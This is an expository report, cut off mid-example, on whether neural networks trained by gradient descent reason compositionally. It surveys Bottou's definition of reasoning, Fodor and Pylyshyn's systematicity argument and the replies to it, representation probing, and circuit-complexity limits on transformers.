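# Can Networks Trained by Gradient Descent Reason Compositionally? How to Judge the Evidence

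## The question, and what "reasoning" means in it

Compositional reasoning means answering a new question by combining separately learned pieces of knowledge according to the structure of the question. Early AI researchers mostly pursued it through explicit symbolic inference. They wrote facts and rules as discrete symbols, and a purpose-built program, such as a theorem prover or an exact probability calculator, worked out what followed. The most ambitious example is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its staff typed in common-sense statements, such as that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. An inference engine could then conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements, according to Nicola Jones in *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific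 American, 2025).

Engineers show a neural network examples instead of writing rules for it, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers improve. Since at least 1988, researchers have disputed whether such a network can reason compositionally without a built-in inference engine. That year, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks of this kind could not explain the orderliness of human thought. Much of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning and how much of the work the network does alone.

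### Networks, vectors and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the products and passes the sum on through a simple nonlinear function. Gradient training sets the weights. The engineers choose a measure of error, the loss *L*, and for each batch of examples a program computes how *L* would change if each weight *w* moved a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

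*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the actual next word. This procedure includes no explicit rules of logic or grammar.

The numbers that a layer passes on form a list, or vector, which is the network's internal representation of its input. Training determines what the vectors represent. In a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Networks can also learn vectors for words. Léon Bottou's *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011) describes a network that assigned 50 numbers to every word in its vocabulary. It was trained to distinguish genuine stretches of text from copies in which a random word had replaced the middle one. Although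 the network had never seen a list of countries, after training the vectors closest to that of "France" belonged to Austria, Belgium and Germany. The closest to "scratched" belonged to "nailed", "smashed" and "punched".

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls standard. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector. In every layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability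 for every possible next token.

One run from input to next token is a forward pass. It has a fixed depth: a transformer with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of this mixing and reworking whether the question is easy or hard. To produce a longer text, a program appends the new token to the input and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

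*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*₀ is the user's input, *M* is the network and ⊕ means "append". The tokens are all that one pass hands on to the next. (Implementations also store intermediate vectors to save time, but the network could recompute these from the tokens.)

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately chose a sugar cube, then justified that answer line by line. A model using a chain of thought listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

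### Bottou's definition

This report frames the question as Bottou did in his essay. He proposed that a plausible definition of reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" means combining things of a certain kind using operations that obey rules. Logic combines statements this way, and Bottou proposed combining trained modules, which are pieces of neural network.

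His leading example is a system that names the person in a photograph. Labelled photographs of every person are hard to collect, but pairs of faces marked as same or different are easy to collect, because two faces in the same picture probably belong to different people and two faces in successive video frames probably belong to the same one. The system has three modules: a preprocessor *P* that turns an image into a compact vector, a comparator *D* that predicts whether two vectors show the same person, and a classifier *C* that turns a vector into a name. The engineer first assembles *D*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂)) and trains it on the pairs. The engineer then drops *D*, attaches *C* to *P*, and trains *C*(*P*(*x*)), which needs only a small number of labelled photographs because *P* already extracts most of what matters about a face.

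Bottou generalised from cases like this to what he called a "reasoning system", a space of models with composition rules that make the space of models correspond to the space of questions. If a question has two parts, the rules determine how to build a model for the whole from the models for the parts. Reading a page of print, for instance, involves finding the characters, recognising each one and judging which strings are plausible language. An engineer can train a module for each job and join them.

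On this account, logic and probability theory are also reasoning systems, and Bottou compared how much each can express and how much computation it requires. First-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is", can express most of mathematics, but a program that uses it has to search a vast discrete space of formulas. If ten moves are open at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences, and a nearly correct one may look no more promising than a hopeless one. Probability theory uses continuous quantities, which lets programs avoid some of this searching, although inference in the general case still requires a lot of computation. It is also less expressive. Someone who sees open umbrellas can infer rain with some confidence, but can't tell from the same probabilities that banning umbrellas would leave the weather unchanged. To express that difference, the computer scientist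 Judea Pearl had to add a new construction to the theory that distinguishes observing an event from forcing it to happen.

People seemed to Bottou to have neither limitation. We look at a scene or hear a sentence and simply know what it means. We can explain ourselves in logical terms afterwards, but he saw no evidence that we had analysed anything logically at the time. He inferred that there is a middle layer between recognising patterns and formal inference, "already a form of reasoning, but not yet formal or logical". This is a weak argument about the mind, since we may take logical steps without being aware of them. But the research programme it led to was clear enough. Researchers would add operations to learning systems one at a time, instead of trying to attach those systems to an all-purpose inference engine.

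### Joining vectors and splitting them again

The operations he mainly had in mind were two trainable modules. The association module takes two vectors and returns one vector of the same size, which should represent the two together. Because the output has the same form as the inputs, the module can be applied again to its own output. For "the cat sat on the mat", five applications reduce six word vectors to one vector for the sentence. The order of joining matters, since "the cat" is a unit of the sentence and "cat sat" is not, so another module scores how meaningful each intermediate vector looks, and a search program picks the grouping with the highest total score. Much as with the word vectors, training replaces a word at random and adjusts the weights so that genuine fragments score higher than damaged ones.

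The dissociation module runs the other way. Given a vector that the association module has made, it should return the two original vectors.

Bottou compared the two modules to the basic operations of Lisp, a programming language with a long history in symbolic AI. In Lisp, *cons* joins two items into a pair, *car* returns the first item of a pair and *cdr* returns the second. A programmer can use these operations to build lists and trees of any shape, including every formula of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). If trained modules could perform these operations, a network could build and take apart structured expressions without anyone having programmed symbols into it.

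The comparison fails in one respect, as Bottou acknowledged. A Lisp pair stores pointers to its two items, so nothing is lost however deep the nesting goes. A vector has a fixed size, so numerical precision limits the depth. For example, a vector of fifty 32-bit numbers holds 1,600 bits, and each word chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand takes about ten bits, so no training method could make the vector store and recover more than about 160 arbitrary words. In exchange, vectors can place similar phrases close together, such as "two men" and "three men". This lets a search or training procedure move towards a better answer in small steps, which is impossible among discrete symbols.

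There was little evidence that the modules worked. In 2009, Vincent Etter had trained an association module on five-word segments of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of a thousand words. The nearest neighbours of "two men" included "two women" and "three children", and those of "red house" included "french house" and "red court". These neighbours are sensible, but the check covered only two-word phrases, which require only one application of the module. Longer phrases were not checked because the number of phrases to compare grows exponentially with their length.

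Bottou also imagined a module that would turn the vector of a present-tense sentence into the vector of its past-tense equivalent, which the dissociation module would then unpack into words. He called how far such manipulations could go "an entirely open question". He was more guarded about full first-order logic, which requires variable binding, a record of which item fills which position, so that the same item can appear in several places. Methods for binding in networks existed, such as Paul Smolensky's tensor products, but Bottou expected any of them to inherit the computational demands of search in first-order logic. He suggested a more modest module that would replace one entity with another throughout a tree, roughly as a reader does when working out what a pronoun refers to.

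A revised version, Bottou (2014), appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. Bottou later added a note on his website, last edited in 2016, saying that he and his colleagues had hoped a network would discover the right groupings in sentences without supervision. But the shape of the tree had very little effect on how good the representations were, and joining the words strictly from left to right worked essentially as well. Two later studies by other groups had persuaded him that "structure discovery won't happen without a new idea". The note does not change his definition. However, if a network scores equally well with the wrong groupings, its score on that task is no evidence that it uses the structure of the sentence.

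### Does the definition let in too much?

One could object that the face recogniser does not look like reasoning. The engineer decided that *P* would be useful for naming people and moved it to its new place, and *C* still needed labelled examples of that task. If there is any reasoning here, the engineer did a good part of it. Bottou's definition doesn't say who has to do the manipulating, but when we ask whether a trained network reasons, the network has to do it. It also has to do it in response to the question it is given, without new training for each new kind of question.

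The useful part of the definition is the correspondence between models and questions. The pieces have to be reusable, and exchanging one part of the question should change the answer in the matching way. Feeding the output of one learned function into another is not enough, because every network with more than one layer does that. A network that has learned each country's capital and which river runs through each city should be able to name the river in a country's capital. It should do this without the shortcut of a stored answer to that exact question, even for countries where no training text made the connection.

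Bottou's list of reasoning systems includes astrology and mythology, which explains the world by reasoning socially about gods. Both combine ideas according to rules, but neither predicts much. So showing that a network composes what it has learned does not show that it gets things right.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, uses a much stricter meaning. The definitions Højer surveys roughly agree that reasoning is thinking about something logically and systematically, and Højer argues that language models don't do this. A language model is a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each context a probability distribution over the next token. Training fits this function to regularities in a body of text, and the training objective doesn't enforce any rule of logic. On this view, apparent reasoning is statistical inference that follows logical patterns where the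 training text did.

Describing a model as a Markov kernel does not show whether it reasons or only mimics reasoning, because the description fits any program that reads a bounded stretch of text and emits the next token, including a theorem prover set up to print its proofs one token at a time. Højer's point about guarantees is stronger. A sound prover derives only what follows from its premises, whereas a trained network may follow a rule in a thousand cases and break it in the next. Højer proposes two measures of this. The first, *ε*, bounds how far the model's output distribution shifts when a text is reworded without changing its logic. The second, *δ*, measures how far the model falls short of certainty about a conclusion that a given rule justifies. A perfect logical reasoner would score zero on both, but Højer thinks such scores would show only how stable the model is. On Bottou's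 definition, low scores on unfamiliar material would be evidence of reasoning, because that definition does not require a guarantee.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) instead separates formal reasoning, the rule-based manipulation of symbols, from informal reasoning, which it describes as intuitive judgment driven by biases and heuristics. Bottou's middle layer fits neither description well, because it is supposed to be intuitive but also have an algebra. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers observe reasoning in language models mainly through behaviour, such as by checking whether a model can maintain a coherent chain of inferences.

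Bottou's definition is useful because it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree. Reasoning systems differ in what they can express, how well they predict and how much computation they need, and logic is only one such system. We can then ask which operations a network can perform on what it has learned, how many it can perform in a row, how far the question can differ from the training examples, and how often the answer is right. A network may be able to reason through two-step questions but not ten-step ones. People who disagree about whether "the network reasons" sometimes agree about the results of every experiment.

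### Three places where the combining can happen

Evidence about "reasoning" in AI comes from three settings, which writers often conflate. A small puzzle from *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), a paper on using formal languages with language models, can illustrate all three. Each cat is a carnivore, and Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is a carnivore?

**One forward pass.** The network reads the puzzle and its next token is "True". If it combined the two premises, it did so in its vectors, within a fixed number of layers. This is latent reasoning, and it is the clearest case of answering without explicit symbolic inference. It would remain so if training had shaped the weights into something that behaves like a rule of logic. The phrase excludes an engine that somebody designed for inference, and a network that had learned its own equivalent would be a strong positive result. (With only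 two possible answers, of course, a guess succeeds half the time.)

With **written steps**, the network first writes that Fae is a cat, that each cat is a carnivore and that Fae is therefore a carnivore, and then answers. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. Because the board keeps the intermediate results, the person can solve problems that take far longer than ten seconds. A network might therefore solve a problem with written steps but fail in one forward pass, in which case the network and its written memory together would have solved it.

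A network that writes out its steps still counts as working "without explicit symbolic inference" in the sense used here, because the surrounding program only appends tokens and doesn't check that one line follows from another. Although someone could call this symbolic inference because rules are applied to discrete symbols, the ability in question is that of the trained weights to apply those rules, which they aren't guaranteed to do correctly.

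Researchers also disagree about whether a model's intermediate text records how it computed its answer. Levy and colleagues point out that a program can compute the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by using the earlier numbers to find each new one, and that nobody would call the printed numbers an explanation of the method. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop calling such text a "thinking trace", and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that intermediate tokens can help performance even when they don't mean what a reader takes them to mean. If so, a sensible-looking derivation is weak evidence about how the network reached its answer, though the answer may still be right.

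A network can rely on **an outside engine** for the inference. The network translates the puzzle into a formal language, something like Cat(Fae) and ∀*x* (Cat(*x*) → Carnivore(*x*)), and a prover derives Carnivore(Fae). LINC, which pairs a language model with a first-order logic prover, and Logic-LM, which uses symbolic solvers, work roughly this way; both appear in the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025). PAL has the model write Python code, then runs the code to compute the answer. The combined system clearly uses explicit symbolic inference.

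The network still has a nontrivial task, because its translation has to respect the structure of the question. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language. The result looked impressive at first but, as Scientific American reports, it implied that the date was touching the object. A correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence would be some evidence of composition in the network, though the derivation that follows is evidence about the prover.

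People disagree about how widely to draw this last category. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that calling code means relying on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. He is right when the code does the inferring. But he extends the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the software around the model contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. Branching code can steer an agent without drawing conclusions about the user's question, and if branching were enough, almost any program wrapped around a network would count as symbolic AI.

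Checkers are harder to classify. A program that only accepts or rejects a finished proof contributes no step to it, but if the network tries again after each rejection, the checker helps steer the search. A checker can also be used during training. The *International AI Safety Report* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code. The model gets a positive signal for desirable outputs and a negative one for undesirable ones. If an automatic checker supplies that signal but plays no part once training is over, the network answers without explicit symbolic inference, even though a symbolic program helped shape its weights.

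Published scores often leave the setting unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent may write a long chain of thought, run a program halfway through and then answer in one sentence. A reader cannot tell from such a system's correct answer where the combining took place unless the testers say which tools were on and whether the model could write before answering.

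## Choosing which claim to test: behaviour, representation or explanation

"The network reasons compositionally" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the network behaves systematically, so that if it can answer questions about "John saw Mary", it can also answer questions about "Mary saw John". It can mean that the network's internal states have parts, say one for John and one for seeing, which it reuses in both sentences. Or it can mean that the network's design explains why it has to be systematic. A test score is direct evidence only about behaviour. People with evidence for one claim often argue with people asking about another, partly because they all trace their question to the same paper.

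### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* is about the human mind. They argued against the connectionists, who hoped that neural networks would replace symbol-processing programs as models of thought. Both sides agreed that the mind has states that represent the world, but they disagreed about how those states are structured. In a symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called "Classical", a complex representation contains simpler ones as parts. Its meaning depends on those parts and their arrangement, and the system's operations respond to the arrangement. In a connectionist network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood it, one representation can only excite or inhibit another.

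They compared two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The expression "A&B" literally contains "A", and the same rule works on much longer expressions. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. It reaches the same conclusion, but the labels are there only for the reader. If someone swapped them, the machine would work exactly as before, because nothing inside the "A&B" node corresponds to A.

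The traditional reason to think that minds resemble the machine with the tape is productivity. People can understand sentences they have never met, and there seems to be no longest sentence. A finite brain could do this by applying rules repeatedly to their own results, as in "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory. People often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, neither of which teaches them any grammar.

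They added that a network cannot separate knowledge from memory in this way. Lengthening the tape of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, adds memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. This argument holds up poorly for transformers, which apply the same weights to short and long texts, up to some limit, and can add to the text as they go.

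Because connectionists would not grant that human abilities are unlimited, Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on systematicity, which concerns only short and ordinary sentences. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, yet have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is like that. If a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then anyone who has mastered this rule and the words gets "the girl loves John" along with "John loves the girl". (Vocabulary does resemble a phrase book, they noted, since a person can know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer".)

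They held that thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called a mind with gaps of this kind "punctate", like that of a person able to think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They were prepared to bet that even animals aren't punctate, since it would be odd to find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

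They argue that inference is orderly in the same way. We don't meet people who can infer that John went shopping from "John and Mary went shopping" but not from "John, Mary and Susan went shopping". A symbol system handles both cases with one operation. The node machine has a separate node and connection for each premise, so its designer could just as easily build a mind that simplifies premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six.

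Meanings also have to stay the same from one premise to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This works because "slower than" means the same relation both times. It isn't enough for the two relations to be similar, or for both to be transitive. If transitivity were enough, "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" would also imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

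Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated an obvious answer: build only networks that have a node for *bRa* whenever they have one for *aRb*, where *a* and *b* are two things and *R* is a relation such as loving. They replied that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. A connectionist would still have to explain the mechanism by which nature produces only minds of that sort.

### A language with four sentences

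Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the argument in a form that separates explanation from behaviour. A symbol system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as something like *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*). This requires the relation, the three names and a way of combining them, so by default the system can also represent *I*(*b*, *a*, *c*). Likewise, it infers "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing *a* with a variable, and it can do the same with *b* or *c*. A network may represent the whole sentence without representing Ann, Bill or Claire separately, in which case nothing guarantees that it can represent the rearranged sentence.

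Suppose a group of minds speaks a language with exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to do it. But the table doesn't explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences, because deleting *bRa* leaves a table that works just as well with three entries. If the minds instead follow the rule "a name, then *R*, then a name", they can't lose *bRa* alone without complicating the rule.

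No behavioural test in this language could distinguish the table from the rule, but tests in larger languages are more informative. With *n* names there are *n*² sentences of this form, so 100 names give 10,000 sentences. The table needs an entry for each sentence, while the rule still needs only the names and one pattern. If a network trained on some of these sentences succeeds on the rest, it isn't using a table of its training examples.

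The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models don't work this way, because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They add that a more careful sceptic will grant this and claim instead that the models interpolate, doing well only on cases sufficiently similar to ones in training. Showing that a model isn't a lookup table therefore doesn't show that it has learned a general rule.

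The restated argument depends heavily on the words "by default". Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that someone could contrive a punctate symbol system by adding a clause that only *a* may come first. They argue that this system would be more complicated and would need a special justification. But then the symbolic explanation relies partly on a preference for simpler systems. If gradient training also favours simple, general solutions over lists of exceptions, that would seem to be an explanation of the same kind, but this preference would still have to be shown.

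### The dilemma, and which half of it matters here

*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma that the 1988 argument poses for connectionists. They have no adequate theory of the mind's architecture unless they can explain the systematicity of thought, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of network parts, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

To "implement" a symbol system is to provide the machinery that runs it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example was the VAX, a computer of the time. Its hardware is a network of elements that pass signals to each other and switch state at thresholds, but at the level where it handles representations, it is a conventional symbol processor. They thought the brain might be similar. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Fodor and Pylyshyn had no principled objection to networks that implement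 symbol systems, but they thought the states of such a network would then be irrelevant to psychology.

If a trained network turned out to implement a symbolic system, that would be a defeat for a connectionist psychologist, but it would still count as compositional reasoning by a trained network, since nobody would have programmed the inference engine. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can in principle compute whatever a symbolic machine can. But they saw no reason to expect a systematic network to emerge from learning, which they regarded as picking up statistical regularities.

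Woydt and colleagues argue that a training method that reliably produced networks with compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single such network would not. Researchers can therefore test part of the demand for an explanation by training many networks from different random starting weights and counting how many turn out systematic. A high count would show that the method reliably produces systematic networks, but the reason it does so would still need explaining.

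### How defenders of networks have replied

Some replies attack the premise that networks lack structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that part of the 1988 reasoning, if valid, would establish a conclusion that is demonstrably false and not the one intended. He traced the mistake to the difference between localist networks, in which one unit stands for one thing, and distributed networks, in which a pattern over many units does.

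Fodor and Pylyshyn used a localist example and said that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. They were right that a pattern can be spread over many units without having meaningful parts. A pattern over a thousand units might stand for "John loves the girl" as a single unanalysed item. Or it might contain a component for John that recurs in other sentences, and we can't tell which from the wiring diagram alone. So we need to check whether a trained network lacks such structure.

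Other researchers built specialised networks to meet the challenge. Paul Smolensky proposed using tensor products to bind each item to its role. He accepted that systematicity comes almost automatically in a symbol system but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several such models and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. One difficulty is that the more structure a designer builds in, the more the network looks like an implementation of a symbol system.

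A different reply is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. They also find a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task easier when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logical form is the same. These findings weaken the claim that human inference is "blatantly systematic". They do much less to weaken the claim that understanding sentences is systematic, since no one has found a speaker who understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

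*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) separates three levels of explanation, using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. A computational-level explanation specifies what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. An algorithmic-level explanation describes the representations and steps that produce or approximate that solution, and an implementation-level explanation describes the physical parts. Marr's example was bird flight, which we can explain through the aerodynamics of lift or through feathers, muscles and bones.

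Logic and grammar could belong at the computational level, as descriptions of the right answers, or at the algorithmic level, as descriptions of the steps a person takes to find them. Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols at the computational level and propose that networks give an increasingly complete account of the algorithmic one. Their main argument is that networks now also produce behaviour once taken as a sign of symbols in the head. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

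This weakens the inference from systematic behaviour to a symbolic mechanism, which was the core of the 1988 argument. It does less to explain why the behaviour is systematic. The networks learned from material that symbol systems generated, including language, computer code and mathematics, and Griffiths and colleagues think this training is critical to the result. They also report that networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data have often failed to generalise systematically, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. They leave open whether large networks implement traditional symbol systems, do something quite unlike them, or fall somewhere in between.

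### Why behaviour alone did not meet the challenge

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that much of this doesn't address Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They wanted an explanation of why punctate minds don't occur, and neither a network with a perfect score nor the four-entry table provides one. Goodale and Mascarenhas raise this objection, among others, to Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 claim that a specially trained network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

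This is a correct reading of the 1988 paper. The behavioural question still matters, because a person who relies on a network's answers cares first whether they are right. Goodale and Mascarenhas also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that current networks without strong built-in constraints fail to produce systematic behaviour, since they tested only Lake and Baroni's small model and close variants of it.

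Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, say the missing evidence is in the network's internal states. They first ask whether a test is valid, meaning that only a systematic solver could pass it. If a shortcut would also work, we can't infer from either success or failure whether the representations are systematic. If the test is valid and the network passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument implies that it has systematic representations, and researchers can look inside to check. Finding none would be remarkable because it would refute that argument. If the network fails a valid test, it may lack such representations, or have them but be unable to use them on that task.

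So critics who agree that the challenge "still stands" would accept different answers. Vegner and colleagues look for structure inside a trained network, Woydt and colleagues look for a reliable way of producing it, and Goodale and Mascarenhas look for a theory from which systematicity follows.

### What it takes for a state to represent something

Looking inside a network helps only if we know what would count as finding a part. Millière and Buckner give two main conditions from the philosophy of representation. An internal state must carry information about what it supposedly represents, and the network must use that information.

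A language model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" has to choose between "is" and "are". Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, that activity contains information about number. The model might not use this information, so researchers then remove or alter it, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb.

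Genuine representations can also be mistaken, and we can use the same methods to check for this. Suppose the model wrongly picks a plural verb for a singular subject. If the probe classifies the internal state as plural, and shifting the state towards singular corrects the verb, we have some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner think a full account also needs a standard of correctness, such as what training selected the state to do.

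Having parts is not enough for reasoning with them, and philosophers disagree about what more is needed. Paul Boghossian's account, among the most demanding, requires that a reasoner take the premises to justify the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs or other attitudes, they cannot reason in this sense, whatever their results on the tests now in use.

Nicholas Shea draws a distinction that experiments can test more easily. Some computations depend on particular contents, as when a model has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others follow the same procedure whatever the content, such as inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a stricter standard, requiring sentence-like representations and a rule meant to preserve truth. Buckner's own minimum is lower, and an animal could meet it by making flexible comparisons using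 something like a mental map. Compositional reasoning, as defined at the start, fits best with Shea's content-independent procedures, because it requires the combination to follow the structure of the question but does not require sentence-like representations.

Millière and Buckner think the case that language models reason is tenuous on the demanding views of reasoning. On the computational views, they see increasingly suggestive evidence that transformers can meet the standard, at least in principle.

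### Competence and performance

Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about pencil and paper relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that a person who once had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill may stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". We would not conclude from this that the person's grammar is deficient.

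Long before language models existed, psychologists found that a subject can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having that ability. In one test of whether animals understand "same" and "different", the animal sees two red shapes and must match them with either two blue shapes or a red one and a blue one. According to Vegner and colleagues, some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items were, without reasoning about the relation. A child who fails to look for a hidden object, on the other hand, may not know that it still exists, or may just have lost interest.

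Griffiths and colleagues argue that researchers should hold people and machines to the same empirical standards. It would be a double standard to explain away errors only when people make them, and successes only when a network achieves them. On their view, if limited memory excuses us for losing track of the man, the boy and the girl, a network's fixed depth may excuse some of its failures on long inputs. Language models also share some human biases. Millière and Buckner report Lampinen and colleagues' finding that language models, like people, are more accurate when the believable conclusion is also the valid one.

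But limited memory excuses a network's errors only if there is independent evidence that it caused them. We have such evidence for people, who improve when they get paper to write on. The equivalent test for a network is to supply the resource it supposedly lacks, for instance by letting it write intermediate steps, and see whether the errors disappear. Limited memory is a poor explanation when a network succeeds with one name and fails with another in a sentence of the same length and form. That failure casts doubt on the network's grasp of the rule, although something else might be interfering, such as how the program splits up the unfamiliar name.

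The same standard can also lead to different verdicts on people and networks. A language model may have been trained on trillions of words, possibly including the test questions, so its correct answer is weaker evidence of a general ability than the same answer from a person who has never seen anything similar. Experimenters can often rule out memorised answers in people by inventing new words or symbols, but for a network they may need to control the training data as well.

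The table applies these points to the three claims and lists results that are evidence for or against each. No single result would be decisive.

| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network behaves systematically | It handles new arrangements about as well as familiar ones, on a test that known shortcuts cannot pass | Its success depends on irrelevant details, such as which name fills a position, even when it has enough memory and room to write |
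| Its internal states have parts that it reuses | Altering the state for one item changes the answers as predicted, and the same alteration works in other sentences and positions | A probe can detect the item but altering it makes no difference, or every sentence needs a different alteration |
| Its design explains why it must be systematic | A theory of its architecture and training predicts when systematicity will appear, and repeated training runs agree | Runs that the theory treats as equivalent produce some systematic networks and some with gaps |

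## Working out what the network could compute

Before testing whether a network has learned to combine facts, we can ask whether any setting of its weights would let it do so. Sometimes we can prove that none would. This is stronger evidence than a failed test because it covers every possible training run. But the proof applies only under the conditions it assumes, usually a single forward pass. The same network may still be able to combine facts when it writes intermediate steps, repeats its layers or calls an outside engine.

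### Why one pass is shallow

Within each layer, a transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. The layers run in sequence, but their number is fixed, so a longer input adds work to each layer without adding sequential steps. This makes transformers fast to train on hardware that does many calculations at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argue in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this parallelism also restricts what transformers can compute.

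Their proof compares transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each take in some bits and output one. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length *n*. The circuits may use threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can add up a long list of numbers and multiply or divide long numbers.

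Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce anything a transformer does in one pass, if the transformer stores its numbers with about log *n* bits of precision, where *n* is the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice. So if a problem lies outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it exactly, in one pass, at every input length.

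The difficulty is showing that a problem lies outside TC⁰. One candidate is deciding whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is consistent with a set of facts. Complexity theorists widely believe this problem is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, just as nobody has proved that P differs from NP. The theorem also concerns exact answers on inputs above some size, which it does not specify.

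### A long list of shuffles

Suppose five objects start in the row A B C D E. One shuffle swaps the first two objects, and another moves the first object to the end. Swapping and then moving gives B A C D E and then A C D E B. Moving and then swapping gives B C D E A and then C B D E A, so the order of the shuffles matters. The task is to find the final row after a list of *n* shuffles. The obvious method is to update the row *n* times, once for each shuffle.

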